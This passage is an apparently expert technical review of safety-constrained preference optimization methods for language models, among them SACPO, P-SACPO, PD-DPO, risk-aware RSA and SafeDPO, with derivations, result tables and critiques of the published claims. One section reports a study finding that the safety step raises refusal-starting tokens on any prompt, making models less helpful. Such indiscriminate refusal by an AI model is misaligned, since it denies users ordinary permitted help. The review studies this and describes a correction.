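For the main experiments, Wachi and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF data and the same Alpaca-7B reproduction as Safe RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the supervised model's, for helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and for harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts from Safe RLHF. They separated the prompts because, in early tests on red-teaming prompts alone, safe models received helpfulness scores that the researchers thought were too high.

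The helpfulness step used β = 0.1. The table gives win rates in percent, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it. The supervised model scores 50 on both by definition.

| β/λ in safety step | λ | DPO, then DPO | KTO, then DPO | DPO, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety step | 0 | 79.2 / 49.0 | 67.8 / 45.8 | 79.2 / 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1 / 57.2 | 73.4 / 67.6 | 66.0 / 52.4 |
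| 0.05 | 2 | 72.2 / 69.7 | 68.1 / 73.0 | 55.6 / 53.0 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 68.5 / 80.5 | 72.5 / 78.9 | 47.9 / 49.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 62.7 / 79.3 | 59.5 / 85.6 | 49.8 / 45.4 |

When both steps use DPO, raising λ weakens the penalty in the safety step and makes the model safer and less helpful, as the theory predicts, up to λ = 4. Raising λ from 4 to 10 lowers helpfulness by another 6 points without improving safety. At λ = 10, the model scores similarly to one trained only for safety with the same penalty, which reached 60.5 on helpfulness and 81.1 on harmlessness, so little of the first step's benefit seems to remain.

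Wachi and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for most of these figures, but these reflect only the variation when GPT-4 grades the same responses three times. They exclude the variation from the choice of prompts, which alone gives a standard error of roughly 4 points for helpfulness (129 prompts) and 5 for harmlessness (83 prompts). The rise in harmlessness from 57 to 81 is far too large to be explained by this variation, but many of the smaller differences between neighboring rows could be.

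### KTO works in the first step only

KTO, the loss for unpaired data, worked well as the helpfulness step. When followed by a DPO safety step, it gave results comparable to those of DPO in both steps. KTO failed as the safety step. Harmlessness never rose above 53, and at the weakest penalty it fell to 45.4, lower than before the step. Helpfulness dropped by as much as 31 points.

Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO doesn't suit safety training and leave the reason open. One problem is visible in the loss itself. Suppose annotators mark a response desirable with probability p. Let z be the KL strength times the response's log ratio, minus a baseline that KTO holds fixed during each update. With equal weights on both kinds of mark, the expected loss is

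p (1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p) σ(z).

This is linear in σ(z), so its minimum lies at one end. If p is above one half, exact training pushes z toward infinity, and if p is below one half, toward minus infinity. The optimal z therefore depends only on whether a response is desirable more often than not, and not on how much more often. DPO preserves the sizes of score gaps, which the factorization requires. But KTO has the same defect in the helpfulness step, where it did no visible damage, so the defect can't be the whole explanation.

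### The order of the steps

Exponential factors can be multiplied in either order, so safety training could come first instead. In the example, starting from the safety-only policy and adding a helpfulness step with β = 1 gives the same solution as before.

Wachi and colleagues tested the reversed order with a penalty of 0.01 in the safety step, followed by helpfulness steps of four strengths:

| Penalty in helpfulness step | Equivalent β and λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
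|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 1 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 and 2.5 | 63.8 | 76.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 and 5 | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 67.2 | 80.7 |

The published table labels the last row 0.05 a second time, but the list of settings implies 0.1. They conclude that the order generally makes little difference, though some results are uneven, most noticeably in the first row. They suggest limited model capacity or imperfect optimization as possible causes.

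Only the last row is directly comparable to a model trained in the usual order, because it has the same β and λ as the model that scored 62.7 and 79.3. The differences of 4.5 and 1.4 points are within the noise, so this pair is consistent with the theory. The first row, which has poor results, has an overall β of 0.01, a KL penalty ten times weaker than in any of the runs that trained for helpfulness first. Very weak penalties also produced garbled text in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, so the weak penalty may explain the poor results better than the training order does.

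Bhandari and colleagues provide a cleaner test on Llama 3.1. They ran two DPO steps in both orders, with the first model as the reference for the second step and the same β throughout, which corresponds to λ = 1. They then measured how often training had moved the model toward the preferred response on held-out pairs:

| Dataset | Step order | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness first | 57.4% | 95.4% |
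| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness first | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness first | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness first | 57.8% | 61.4% |

Models trained in the two orders score within 2.4 points of each other on every measure, close to what sampling error on about 1,000 pairs would produce. However, the average size of the preference was 16% to 28% larger in all four comparisons when harmlessness training came first. With one training run per order, it is hard to tell whether this difference would recur.

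Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a later training step makes a model forget an earlier one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4% during the safety step. Some of that loss is intended, because a policy trained for r − λc should prefer the safer response on some of the pairs where the labels conflict. They also found that the second step's updates were almost perpendicular to the gradient of the first objective in every setting, so the second step was not simply undoing the first.

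### P-SACPO: averaging two models

P-SACPO, the practical variant, avoids a separate training run for every candidate λ. The developer trains the helpful model π_r, then runs one safety step with a deliberately large multiplier, λ_max. The two models correspond to multipliers of 0 and λ_max, and the correct value should lie between them. The developer then averages the two models' weights, with a share of q for the safer model and 1 − q for the helpful one. Trying a new q requires testing the merged model but no further training.

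λ_max must be at least as large as the correct multiplier. Wachi and colleagues bound the correct value using any policy that is safely under the limit. The bound is the optimal policy's objective (reward minus KL penalty) minus the safe policy's objective, divided by the safe policy's slack. In the example, a policy that always refuses has an objective of −1.61 and a slack of 1, and the optimum is 1.08, so the correct multiplier is at most 2.69. Its actual value is 0.66. The developer doesn't know the optimum in advance, but the best value without the constraint, here 1.55, can replace it and gives a slightly looser bound.

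The idea has an exact version, which averages the two models' log-probabilities instead of their weights:

(1 − q) log π_r + q log π_λmax = log π_ref + (r − q λ_max c)/β + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the optimal policy at multiplier q λ_max. With λ_max = 2 in the running example, the safer model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.009, 0.796 and 0.195. Mixing the two models' log-probabilities with q = 0.33 and normalizing gives 0.333, 0.535 and 0.131, which is the solution at λ = 0.66. Averaging the probabilities instead, with the same q, would give A a probability of 0.53.

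Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove the same kind of result for changing the strength of a KL penalty after training. Computing their exact mixture requires a sum over all possible responses, so in practice they mix the two models' scores for each next token. This is an approximation because it normalizes at every token rather than once over whole responses. Running both models also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

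Averaging weights gives a single model that takes no extra compute to run. If the two models are close together, a token's score changes almost linearly between them, so averaging the weights approximates mixing the scores. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried both on the chat model Zephyr-7B and found that averaging weights worked, but not as well as mixing scores. Mixing scores became less accurate beyond the trained model (q > 1). This supports using a large λ_max in P-SACPO, since the developer then only has to search between the two models.

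### How well the merged models did

Wachi and colleagues set λ_max to 10 and tried three values of q. They compared the results with naive merging, which averages a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model, both trained from the original reference model:

| Larger share in the mixture | P-SACPO: helpfulness / harmlessness | Naive merging: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 79.8 / 54.5 | 81.6 / 58.8 |
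| Equal shares | 78.7 / 65.1 | 75.9 / 61.7 |
| Safer model | 76.4 / 76.8 | 69.4 / 69.0 |

(The published table repeats one of the naive mixing ratios, so the order of those rows here follows the scores.)

P-SACPO beats naive merging most clearly when the safer model has more weight, by 7 points on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness. When the helpful model has more weight, naive merging scored slightly higher on both. Small test sets make any single difference uncertain, but the pattern matches the formulas. Mixing the log-probabilities of a helpfulness-only and a safety-only model multiplies the helpfulness reward term by 1 − q, so a mixture with three quarters of its weight on safety keeps only a quarter of that term. In P-SACPO, both models contain the whole reward term, and q changes only the safety term.

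The merged models also scored well against separately trained ones. At q = 0.75, P-SACPO beat the two-step DPO model with λ = 2 by 4 points on helpfulness and 7 on harmlessness.

But q is a poor guide to the multiplier λ. At q = 0.25 the target is λ = 2.5, but the merged model scored only 54.5 for harmlessness, while the models trained at λ = 2 and λ = 4 scored 69.7 and 80.5. At q = 0.5 the target is λ = 5, but the merged model scored between the models trained at λ = 1 and λ = 2. Averaging weights thus improved safety less than the formula for log-probabilities implies, although imperfect training of the separate models may explain part of the gap. A developer should choose q by measuring how safe merged models are rather than by calculating it from λ.

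### Side effects of the safety step

In a later study by the same group, *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) looked for harms that can be missed when safety is measured with a single overall score. They tested SACPO models on 4,488 red-teaming prompts spread evenly over 66 categories. The models were fairly safe overall but still weak on some topics, especially adult content. Lowering β/λ helped more than training longer, but it made the models less helpful and sometimes corrupted their text. The study also removed 577 pairs in which the response labeled safer was clearly less safe according to an automatic classifier. This made the models safer at the same settings but did not improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

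They also found that the safety step makes refusals more likely whatever the prompt. They gave the models prompts made of random tokens and compared the scores of possible next tokens before and after the step. The scores of tokens that begin refusals had risen far more than those of other tokens, and the effect grew as β/λ shrank. Deleting nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words did not remove the effect.

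The exact solution has no such bias. If all responses to a prompt are equally safe, the factor exp(−λc/β) is the same for each and the safety step changes nothing. Tran and colleagues attribute the bias to overfitting on a dataset that covers a limited range of topics. To correct it, they estimate the average change in token scores on 500 random prompts and subtract it from the scores of the first 20 tokens of every response. For a model trained with β/λ = 0.025, this raised the helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high. Some responses were unhelpful even without the opening refusal.

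### A risk-averse version

SACPO constrains average cost, so a model can satisfy the constraint even if it occasionally gives severely harmful answers. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two steps but replaces averages with risk measures, which give more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

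Suppose a response that starts with a certain word is harmless nine times in ten, with a cost of −1, and very harmful otherwise, with a cost of 9. The average cost is 0, so an ordinary constraint that keeps the average at or below zero would allow the word. But the average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 4, so a risk-averse method would make the word less likely.

The method, RSA, applies its risk measure at every token, working backward from the end of the response. It builds on *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which uses token-level risk measures without a safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the risk-averse optimum can still be reached from the helpfulness-trained policy. They report high helpfulness and far fewer rare, severe harms in their experiments.

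Applying the measure at each token makes the problem tractable, but it is more conservative than applying it once to the finished response, and it makes the limit harder to interpret. A developer who wants the worst 5% of responses to stay below a certain cost can't simply use that cost as RSA's limit, because caution accumulates from token to token.

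## Adjusting the safety multiplier around two-step training

SACPO gives the right policy if λ is right, but the developer has to find λ by trying values. PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO; Du et al., posted October 2025, revised February 2026) automates this search. It trains a helpful model once, then trains for safety several times, adjusting λ after each safety run according to how harmful the new model's responses are.

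### Solving for the cost

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy at a given λ:

r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) = β log( π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z_λ(x).

MODPO solves an equation of this kind for the reward and fits the result to helpfulness labels. Du and colleagues solve it for the cost:

c(x, y) = (1/λ) [ r(x, y) − β log( π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log Z_λ(x) ].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators judge y_h more harmful than y_s with probability σ(c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_s)). Inserting the formula for c removes Z_λ(x), since both responses answer the same prompt, but the difference between their rewards remains. PD-DPO takes this difference from the helpfulness-trained model π_r, whose log ratios imply the rewards. Write ρ_r(y) for log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) and ρ(y) for the same log ratio of the policy in training, π_θ. The loss for a safety pair is then

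−log σ( (β/λ) [ (ρ_r(y_h) − ρ(y_h)) − (ρ_r(y_s) − ρ(y_s)) ] ).

The labels are the annotators' own safety preferences, so PD-DPO relabels nothing, and it needs no reward model.

In the running example at λ = 0.66, the helpful model has ρ_r(A) − ρ_r(B) = 1, and the correct policy has ρ(A) − ρ(B) = −0.98. The bracket is 1.98, and dividing by 0.66 gives 3. Since σ(3) is 95%, the policy fits the safety labels exactly.

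Du and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the same solutions as fitting a cost model to the safety preferences and then finding the best policy for r − λc. Their proof considers only policies whose implied rewards and costs stay within fixed bounds, but they left these bounds out of the experiments. Without them, the implied cost gap can grow without limit when the same response wins every stored comparison. C-DPO has the same problem because its winners are fixed.

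### The same loss as SACPO's safety step

The loss has a simpler form. Both log ratios in ρ_r(y) − ρ(y) have π_ref in the denominator, so it cancels:

ρ_r(y) − ρ(y) = −log( π_θ(y | x) / π_r(y | x) ).

The remaining loss is ordinary DPO on safety pairs, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the KL strength. Wachi and colleagues derived the same loss for SACPO's second step. The simpler form also saves memory, because the safety run doesn't need the original reference model.

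For a fixed λ, the two methods can therefore differ only in how the developer runs them. Both teams used the same Alpaca-7B reference model, the PKU-SafeRLHF data and three passes through the pairs, but several settings differ:

| Setting in the safety step | PD-DPO | SACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Reference model | Helpful model |
| β/λ, with β = 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.01 |
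| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| Pairs per update | 8 | 256, if all eight processors shared the work |
| Updates in three passes | About 10,000 | About 300 |

The starting weights make no difference if training reaches the optimum, but they do if it stops early. In the example with λ = 0.66, the loss compares these implied chances with the labels:

| Judgment | Frequency in the labels | Implied at the start, from the reference model | Implied at the start, from the helpful model |
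|---|---|---|---|
| A more harmful than B | 95% | 82% | 50% |
| B more harmful than C | 50% | 82% | 50% |

PD-DPO starts from the reference model, which is already close to the ideal policy on the first pair but still has to learn to prefer the helpful answer B to the refusal C. SACPO starts from the helpful model, which already ranks the second pair correctly but still has to learn to avoid A. Stopping early should therefore leave PD-DPO less helpful than the ideal policy and SACPO more harmful.

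Du and colleagues report that PD-DPO outperforms SACPO. They downloaded the SACPO model that Wachi and colleagues released, which has β/λ = 0.025, the same as PD-DPO at λ = 4. If the released model used DPO in both steps, the losses are identical, and any gap between these two models comes from the starting weights, the learning rate, the batch size, the helpful model or chance. The number of updates alone could matter a good deal. The reported gap is evidence for one set of training settings over another. Retraining both models with everything but the starting weights held equal would be more informative.

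### The multiplier update

What PD-DPO adds to SACPO is the loop around the safety step. After training the helpful model, the algorithm repeats four steps for K rounds:

1. Train a policy on the safety pairs with the current λ.
2. Sample prompts, and have the policy answer each one.
3. Ask annotators several times whether each response is safe, and estimate the average cost from their answers.
4. Set λ_new = λ + α (estimated cost − limit), then move λ to the nearest end of an allowed interval if it falls outside.

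The safe/unsafe judgments supply the zero point that step 4 needs and safety preferences lack. Step 1 works without it.

Du and colleagues turn judgments into a cost by assuming, as Safe RLHF does, that an annotator calls a response unsafe with probability σ(c(x, y)), where σ is the logistic function. If a share z of the annotators calls it unsafe, the estimated cost is the inverse of σ at z, log( z / (1 − z) ). For example, three "unsafe" votes out of ten give a cost of −0.85.

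This estimate is infinite whenever all annotators agree. Answer A has a cost of 2, so each annotator should call it unsafe 88% of the time, and ten annotators would all do so in 28% of cases. With only one judgment, the estimate is always plus or minus infinity.

The error bound that Du and colleagues prove therefore requires many judgments per response. For costs between −2 and 2, as in the running example, with 1,000 responses in each of ten rounds and 95% confidence, it requires almost 1,100. If costs can reach 20, as the scores of Safe RLHF's cost model do, it requires more than 10^18. These are worst-case figures, and a standard correction, adding half a vote to each side, avoids the infinite values. But a developer could not carry out the procedure as written with human annotators.

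Step 4 keeps λ between 0 and 2ρ, where ρ is an upper bound on the correct multiplier. P-SACPO uses the same bound to choose λ_max. In the example, ρ can be 2.69, so λ stays between 0 and 5.38. Du and colleagues treat ρ as a setting to tune. At λ = 0 the loss would divide by zero, but no training is needed because the best policy is the helpful model itself.

Their step size is α = λ₁ / (C_max √K), where λ₁ is the starting multiplier and C_max is the largest possible size of a cost. A low starting value therefore also makes every later step small. With 16 rounds and exact cost estimates, the running example gives:

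| Starting λ | Step size | λ in the last round | Average cost over all rounds | Cost in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The average matters because the algorithm returns one of the 16 policies at random, and its theoretical guarantee applies to that random choice. Starting from 0.25, the returned policy is on average slightly more harmful than the reference model, whose cost is 0.50. More rounds would fix this, but each round is another DPO run. Du and colleagues say that PD-DPO trains two models where most earlier methods train three, but they are counting kinds of model. The full algorithm trains one helpful model and K safety models.

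Like C-DPO, the full algorithm is not strictly offline, because updating λ requires fresh responses in every round.

### What Du and colleagues ran

Because human judgments of fresh responses are expensive, Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. The first has no loop and keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. This makes it strictly offline and leaves the choice of λ to the developer, as SACPO does.

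The second version, PD-DPO-adaLag, starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and replaces the annotators with an existing cost model from the Safe RLHF project. It trains for 20 steps with batches of 16, which took less than an hour on four GH200 processors. The cost estimate is an average over a window of 128 entries. As in Safe RLHF, the updates apply to the logarithm of λ, and λ has a ceiling of 10.

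As intended, the multiplier first rose from 2 because the policy's cost was above the limit, then fell once the cost dropped below it. But with 20 steps in total, the policy is never fully trained at any one value of λ, so this version resembles Safe RLHF's alternating updates more than the algorithm in the proofs. A developer with a cost model could avoid the loop by computing λ from the helpful model's samples and running the safety step once.

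### Changing the cost limit

Du and colleagues trained the adaptive version with four limits and scored the models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

| Limit | Test cost | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Both scores rise as the limit loosens, as expected. But the test costs can't show whether a model met its limit, because training used a different cost model, whose scale may not match.

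The changes are suspiciously large. Loosening the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the reward by 5.7 points. If the update has the same form as in Safe RLHF, whose code Du and colleagues built on, a difference of 0.005 in the limit changes λ by about 0.5% per step while λ is near 2, or roughly 10% over the whole run. That seems too little to explain the jump. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, but the table has no repeated runs to measure it.

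Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 for their main results because it gave a good trade-off. They tuned the limit, although the point of a constraint is that the developer can state it in advance. The limit is also above zero, so it permits responses that the training cost model rates as unsafe on average.

A bigger problem is that these numbers don't fit the claim that the adaptive version is much better than the λ = 2 model it starts from. At the chosen limit, the adaptive version has a test cost of 3.05 and a reward of −9.96. With the same scoring models and test prompts, the model trained at a fixed λ = 3 did far better on both, with a cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14. Du and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the evidence that 20 adaptive steps improve the model is weak.

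### Weakening the helpful model

In another experiment, Du and colleagues kept λ at 3 and trained the helpful model on smaller shares of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs:

| Share of helpfulness pairs | Approximate number | Test cost | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27,000 | −10.60 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 2,700 | −11.51 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 1,350 | −11.76 | −0.40 |
| 1% | 270 | −12.12 | −0.69 |

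Reward falls as the amount of training data shrinks. Du and colleagues attribute this to less accurate reward information from the helpful model, which is probably part of the cause. But if the other settings stay the same, a model trained on 270 pairs also gets about a hundredth as many updates, so it stays closer to the reference model. Its implied rewards are then too small, which has the same effect as a larger λ and would explain why cost falls along with reward.

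The running example shows the extreme case, where the helpful model has learned nothing and so equals the reference model. At λ = 3, the final policy should give the helpful, safe answer B 80% of the time and refuse 20%. Without the helpfulness step, it gives B 60% of the time and refuses 40%. It almost never gives A in either case.

Cutting 99% of the helpfulness data in this experiment lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, while the rewards for two nearly identical limits in the other table differ by 5.7 points. This might encourage developers with few helpfulness labels, but safety already dominates the combined score at λ = 3, so the helpful model may matter more at smaller multipliers.

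### Collecting new preferences

A policy can't learn from stored pairs about kinds of response they don't contain. Du and colleagues therefore propose an online variant, O-PD-DPO, which collects new comparisons in every round. The current policy and a fixed baseline policy each answer a set of prompts, and annotators compare the answers on helpfulness and safety. The algorithm adds these comparisons to the training data, then retrains both the helpful model and the safety-trained one.

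The variant adds an exploration bonus to the reward and subtracts another from the cost. Both bonuses are large for responses that few comparisons cover, and they shrink as comparisons accumulate. This makes unfamiliar responses look more helpful and less harmful than the data suggest, so the policy gives them more often, which produces the missing comparisons.

Du and colleagues prove guarantees for this variant but did not include it in their experiments, and the version in the proofs is impractical. It treats all responses as unrelated, so it cannot use a comparison involving one answer to learn about a paraphrase of that answer. It also requires nearly 32,000 new comparisons per round for a problem the size of the running example, with ten rounds, 95% confidence and a regularization constant of 1.

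The bonus on cost is also an odd choice for a safety method. It counts responses as less harmful when the data cover them poorly, and the algorithm returns one of the policies trained this way. A developer worried about rare harms would probably want the opposite in the final model, with unfamiliar responses counted as more harmful until annotators have judged them.

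## Training from safe and unsafe labels without a cost model

PD-DPO and the methods before it limit the average cost, so they all need the right safety multiplier. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every unsafe response to have zero probability, which removes the multiplier from the solution. A developer needs only helpfulness preferences, a safe/unsafe label for each response and one DPO run.

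### The strict limit and its solution

The constraint is c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy can give. Dai and colleagues also started from this constraint, before settling for one on the average of c. Constraining every response rules out "safety compensation", where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues use this term in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

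Kim and colleagues build the constraint into the reward:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if the response is safe, and −∞ if it is unsafe.

The formula for the best KL-penalized policy still applies. Since exp(−∞) is zero, it gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) for safe responses, and 0 for unsafe ones,

where Z(x) sums over the safe responses only. This is the reward-only policy with the unsafe responses removed and the rest rescaled. In the running example, B and C have weights of 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2:

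| | Reference | Average limit of 0 | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 0.535 | 0.803 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.197 |
| Expected reward | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Expected cost | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward minus KL penalty | 1.30 | 1.08 | 0.02 |

The strict limit requires a large KL divergence from the reference model here because that model gives A half the time. If safe responses have a total probability of δ under the reference model, any strictly safe policy has a KL divergence of at least log(1/δ), which is 0.69 in this case.

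The developer also can't set the safety limit, because the annotators' definition of "unsafe" determines it. A slightly harmful answer and a catastrophic one both have a reward of −∞, and making a safe answer safer doesn't raise its reward. If the refusal had a cost of −3 instead of −1, a method with a large λ would favor it over B, but the strict solution would stay the same.

### Keep, swap or discard

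DPO yields this policy if the preference labels follow r_c. Between two safe responses, r_c equals the ordinary reward, so the helpfulness label is already right. Between a safe response and an unsafe one, the gap is infinite and the safe one always wins. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the stored pairs by a simple rule:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap winner and loser.
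- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the running example, annotators find A more helpful than B 73% of the time. The rule swaps those pairs, so B wins every comparison with A. Pairs of B and C stay as they are, and B wins 73% of them.

Pairs with two unsafe responses are discarded because the ideal policy gives neither response. *BSO* adds that ranking two responses that should both have almost no probability provides no useful training signal. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) kept these pairs in an earlier version of *SafeDPO* and treated the more helpful response as the winner. The two versions report identical figures for the main ablations and the model sizes, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

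### The safety margin

Swapping alone may suppress unsafe responses only gradually, so Kim and colleagues add a safety margin Δ ≥ 0. Let h be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let ρ(y) again be log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). After the editing, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β (ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)) − (h_l − h_w) Δ ).

If both responses are safe, the margin term is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. If the loser is unsafe, the loss subtracts Δ from the gap between winner and loser, so the policy needs a larger gap to reach the same loss.

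Swapping a pair in which annotators preferred A to B makes B the winner and A the loser. The loss is then −log σ(u − Δ), where u = β(ρ(B) − ρ(A)). The pair's weight in the gradient is σ(Δ − u), which determines how strongly each update pushes the two responses apart.

| u | A's probability relative to B's | Loss and weight, Δ = 0 | Loss and weight, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 1.67 | 0.69 and 0.50 | 10.00 and 1.00 |
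| 0.98 (solution for the average limit) | 0.62 | 0.32 and 0.27 | 9.02 and 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.007 and 0.007 | 5.01 and 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.00005 and 0.00005 | 0.69 and 0.50 |

At the start, even a very large margin at most doubles the pair's weight, from one half to one. The margin has its main effect later, because it keeps the weight near one until u approaches Δ. Suppose an update with a weight of one raises u by 0.01. After 1,000 updates, u is about 2.2 without a margin and 9.4 with Δ = 10. Without the margin, reaching 9.4 would take more than 1.2 million updates.

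The margin applies to log ratios multiplied by β. In the experiments β is 0.1, so Δ = 10 corresponds to a gap of 100 in the log ratios themselves. For responses of 100 tokens, that is a factor of e per token.

### What the strict solution assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that the strict constraint and the infinite penalty have the same solution, that the edited pairs give the same loss as preferences that follow r_c, and that Δ doesn't change the optimal policy.

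The proof about the infinite penalty starts with a finite penalty P on every unsafe response. It assumes that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. The best policy then gives unsafe responses a total probability of at most ε once

P ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log( (1 − δ)/δ ) + β log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

In the running example, this bound gives a penalty of 6.6 to bring A down to 1%, though 5.9 is enough. As P grows, the policy converges to the strict solution.

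The assumption about δ is mild for the formula, because a refusal is always possible and δ enters only through a logarithm. In the example, a δ of one in a million raises the required penalty by only 13.8. The earlier version of the paper required a single safe response with probability δ, which is much harder to satisfy because any particular long text has a tiny probability. A small δ is a bigger problem for the data, because the rule discards pairs with two unsafe responses. If only 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are safe, the rule discards 98% of the pairs sampled for that prompt.

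Discarding pairs of unsafe responses is also the weak point in the proof that the edited pairs are equivalent. The reward gap for such a pair is −∞ minus −∞, which is undefined, and the proof treats the pair as outside the preference distribution. But a finite penalty P lowers both rewards equally, so the preference between the responses still depends on helpfulness, however large P becomes. The limit as P grows supports the older rule, which kept these pairs. With unlimited data and exact training, the choice makes no difference because both responses end up with zero probability.

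Correct labels matter more. Under the noise model of Dai and colleagues, a single annotator labels A unsafe 88% of the time and labels B or C unsafe 27% of the time. After the editing, A still wins 13% of its remaining comparisons with B. Some of these wins come from pairs where the annotator labeled both responses safe, and others from pairs where the annotator labeled A safe and B unsafe.

Exact DPO training on such data, with pairs sampled from the reference model and no margin, gives A a probability of 13%, not zero. The infinite penalty becomes a moderate one that depends on how often annotators make mistakes. The policy's expected cost is −0.61, which is well within an average limit of zero, but the policy doesn't meet the strict limit that motivated the method. A majority vote among several annotators would reduce the problem.

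The equivalence also concerns expected losses over all possible pairs, but a stored dataset covers only a few of them. A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it cannot assign a probability of exactly zero. The trained model can therefore approach the strict limit but not reach it.

### Whether the margin changes the optimum

The argument that Δ is harmless is that a safe response always wins against an unsafe one, so the ideal gap between them is infinite, as with C-DPO's fixed winners, and therefore larger than any margin. The proof in the earlier version relies on "∞ + Δ = ∞".

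This is correct if the labels are perfect and training never ends. Real training stops at a finite gap, and the calculation with 1,000 updates shows that this gap depends heavily on Δ. Aiming for an ever larger gap on a fixed set of pairs also makes overfitting more likely. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overfitting as severe in safety training.

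The argument fails when labels are noisy, even with endless training. The unsafe response then wins some comparisons, so the best gap is finite and depends on the margin. With the single annotator from before, and considering only A and B, exact training makes A 0.24 times as likely as B without a margin and 0.04 times as likely with Δ = 2. In this setting Δ acts as an extra penalty on unsafe responses, so the developer is choosing a trade-off after all.

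Kim and colleagues also propose applying their data rule and margin to other preference losses, and state that the guarantees carry over. They do not test this, and the claim about the margin is wrong for at least one of their examples. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, (u − 1)², instead of the logistic loss. *Suan* (2026) notes that the squared loss is meant to stop the gap between preferred and rejected responses from growing without bound. With the margin, the loss for a safe winner and an unsafe loser becomes (u − Δ − 1)², which is smallest at u = 1 + Δ, so the optimal gap is finite and Δ sets it directly. For A and B alone, the optimum makes A 0.61 times as likely as B when Δ = 0, and 0.00003 times as likely when Δ = 10.

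### The prompts that disappear

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe removes the largest share of training data from the prompts where the model most needs correction. If the model that wrote the stored responses is unsafe with probability q on some prompt, both responses in a pair are unsafe with probability q². The rule therefore discards a quarter of the pairs at q = 0.5 and 81% at q = 0.9.

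Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe could remove nearly half of the training set. In the first round of Safe RLHF data, both responses are unsafe in 44% of pairs, and only one is unsafe in 15%. If the training set has similar proportions, about a quarter of the remaining pairs would directly compare a safe response with an unsafe one.

Training on other prompts can still help, because the network may learn a general habit of avoiding harmful answers. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with its reference model on 798 test prompts, using an automatic cost model as the judge:

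| Reference model's response | Number of prompts | SafeDPO's response unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 363 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Unsafe | 435 | 24 (5.5%) |

SafeDPO succeeded on most of the prompts that the reference model failed, so discarding pairs didn't prevent it from learning. All but one of its failures were on prompts that the reference model had also failed. Hard prompts would probably account for most failures under any data rule, so the table can't show how much discarding the pairs contributed. A run that kept the pairs and used the same seed would help settle this.

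A developer could also repair these pairs with little effort by replacing one of the two unsafe responses with a written refusal. The proof already assumes that every prompt has a safe response, and this change would put one in the data.

### What the swapped pairs contribute

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the Alpaca-7B reproduction on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K to obtain the reference model. They then trained on the same dataset with β = 0.1, three passes through the data and a default margin of 10. Safe RLHF's later "unified" reward and cost models scored one response to each test prompt. The harmless ratio is the share of responses with a cost of zero or less. Helpfulness is scaled so that the reference model scores 0 and DPO trained on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

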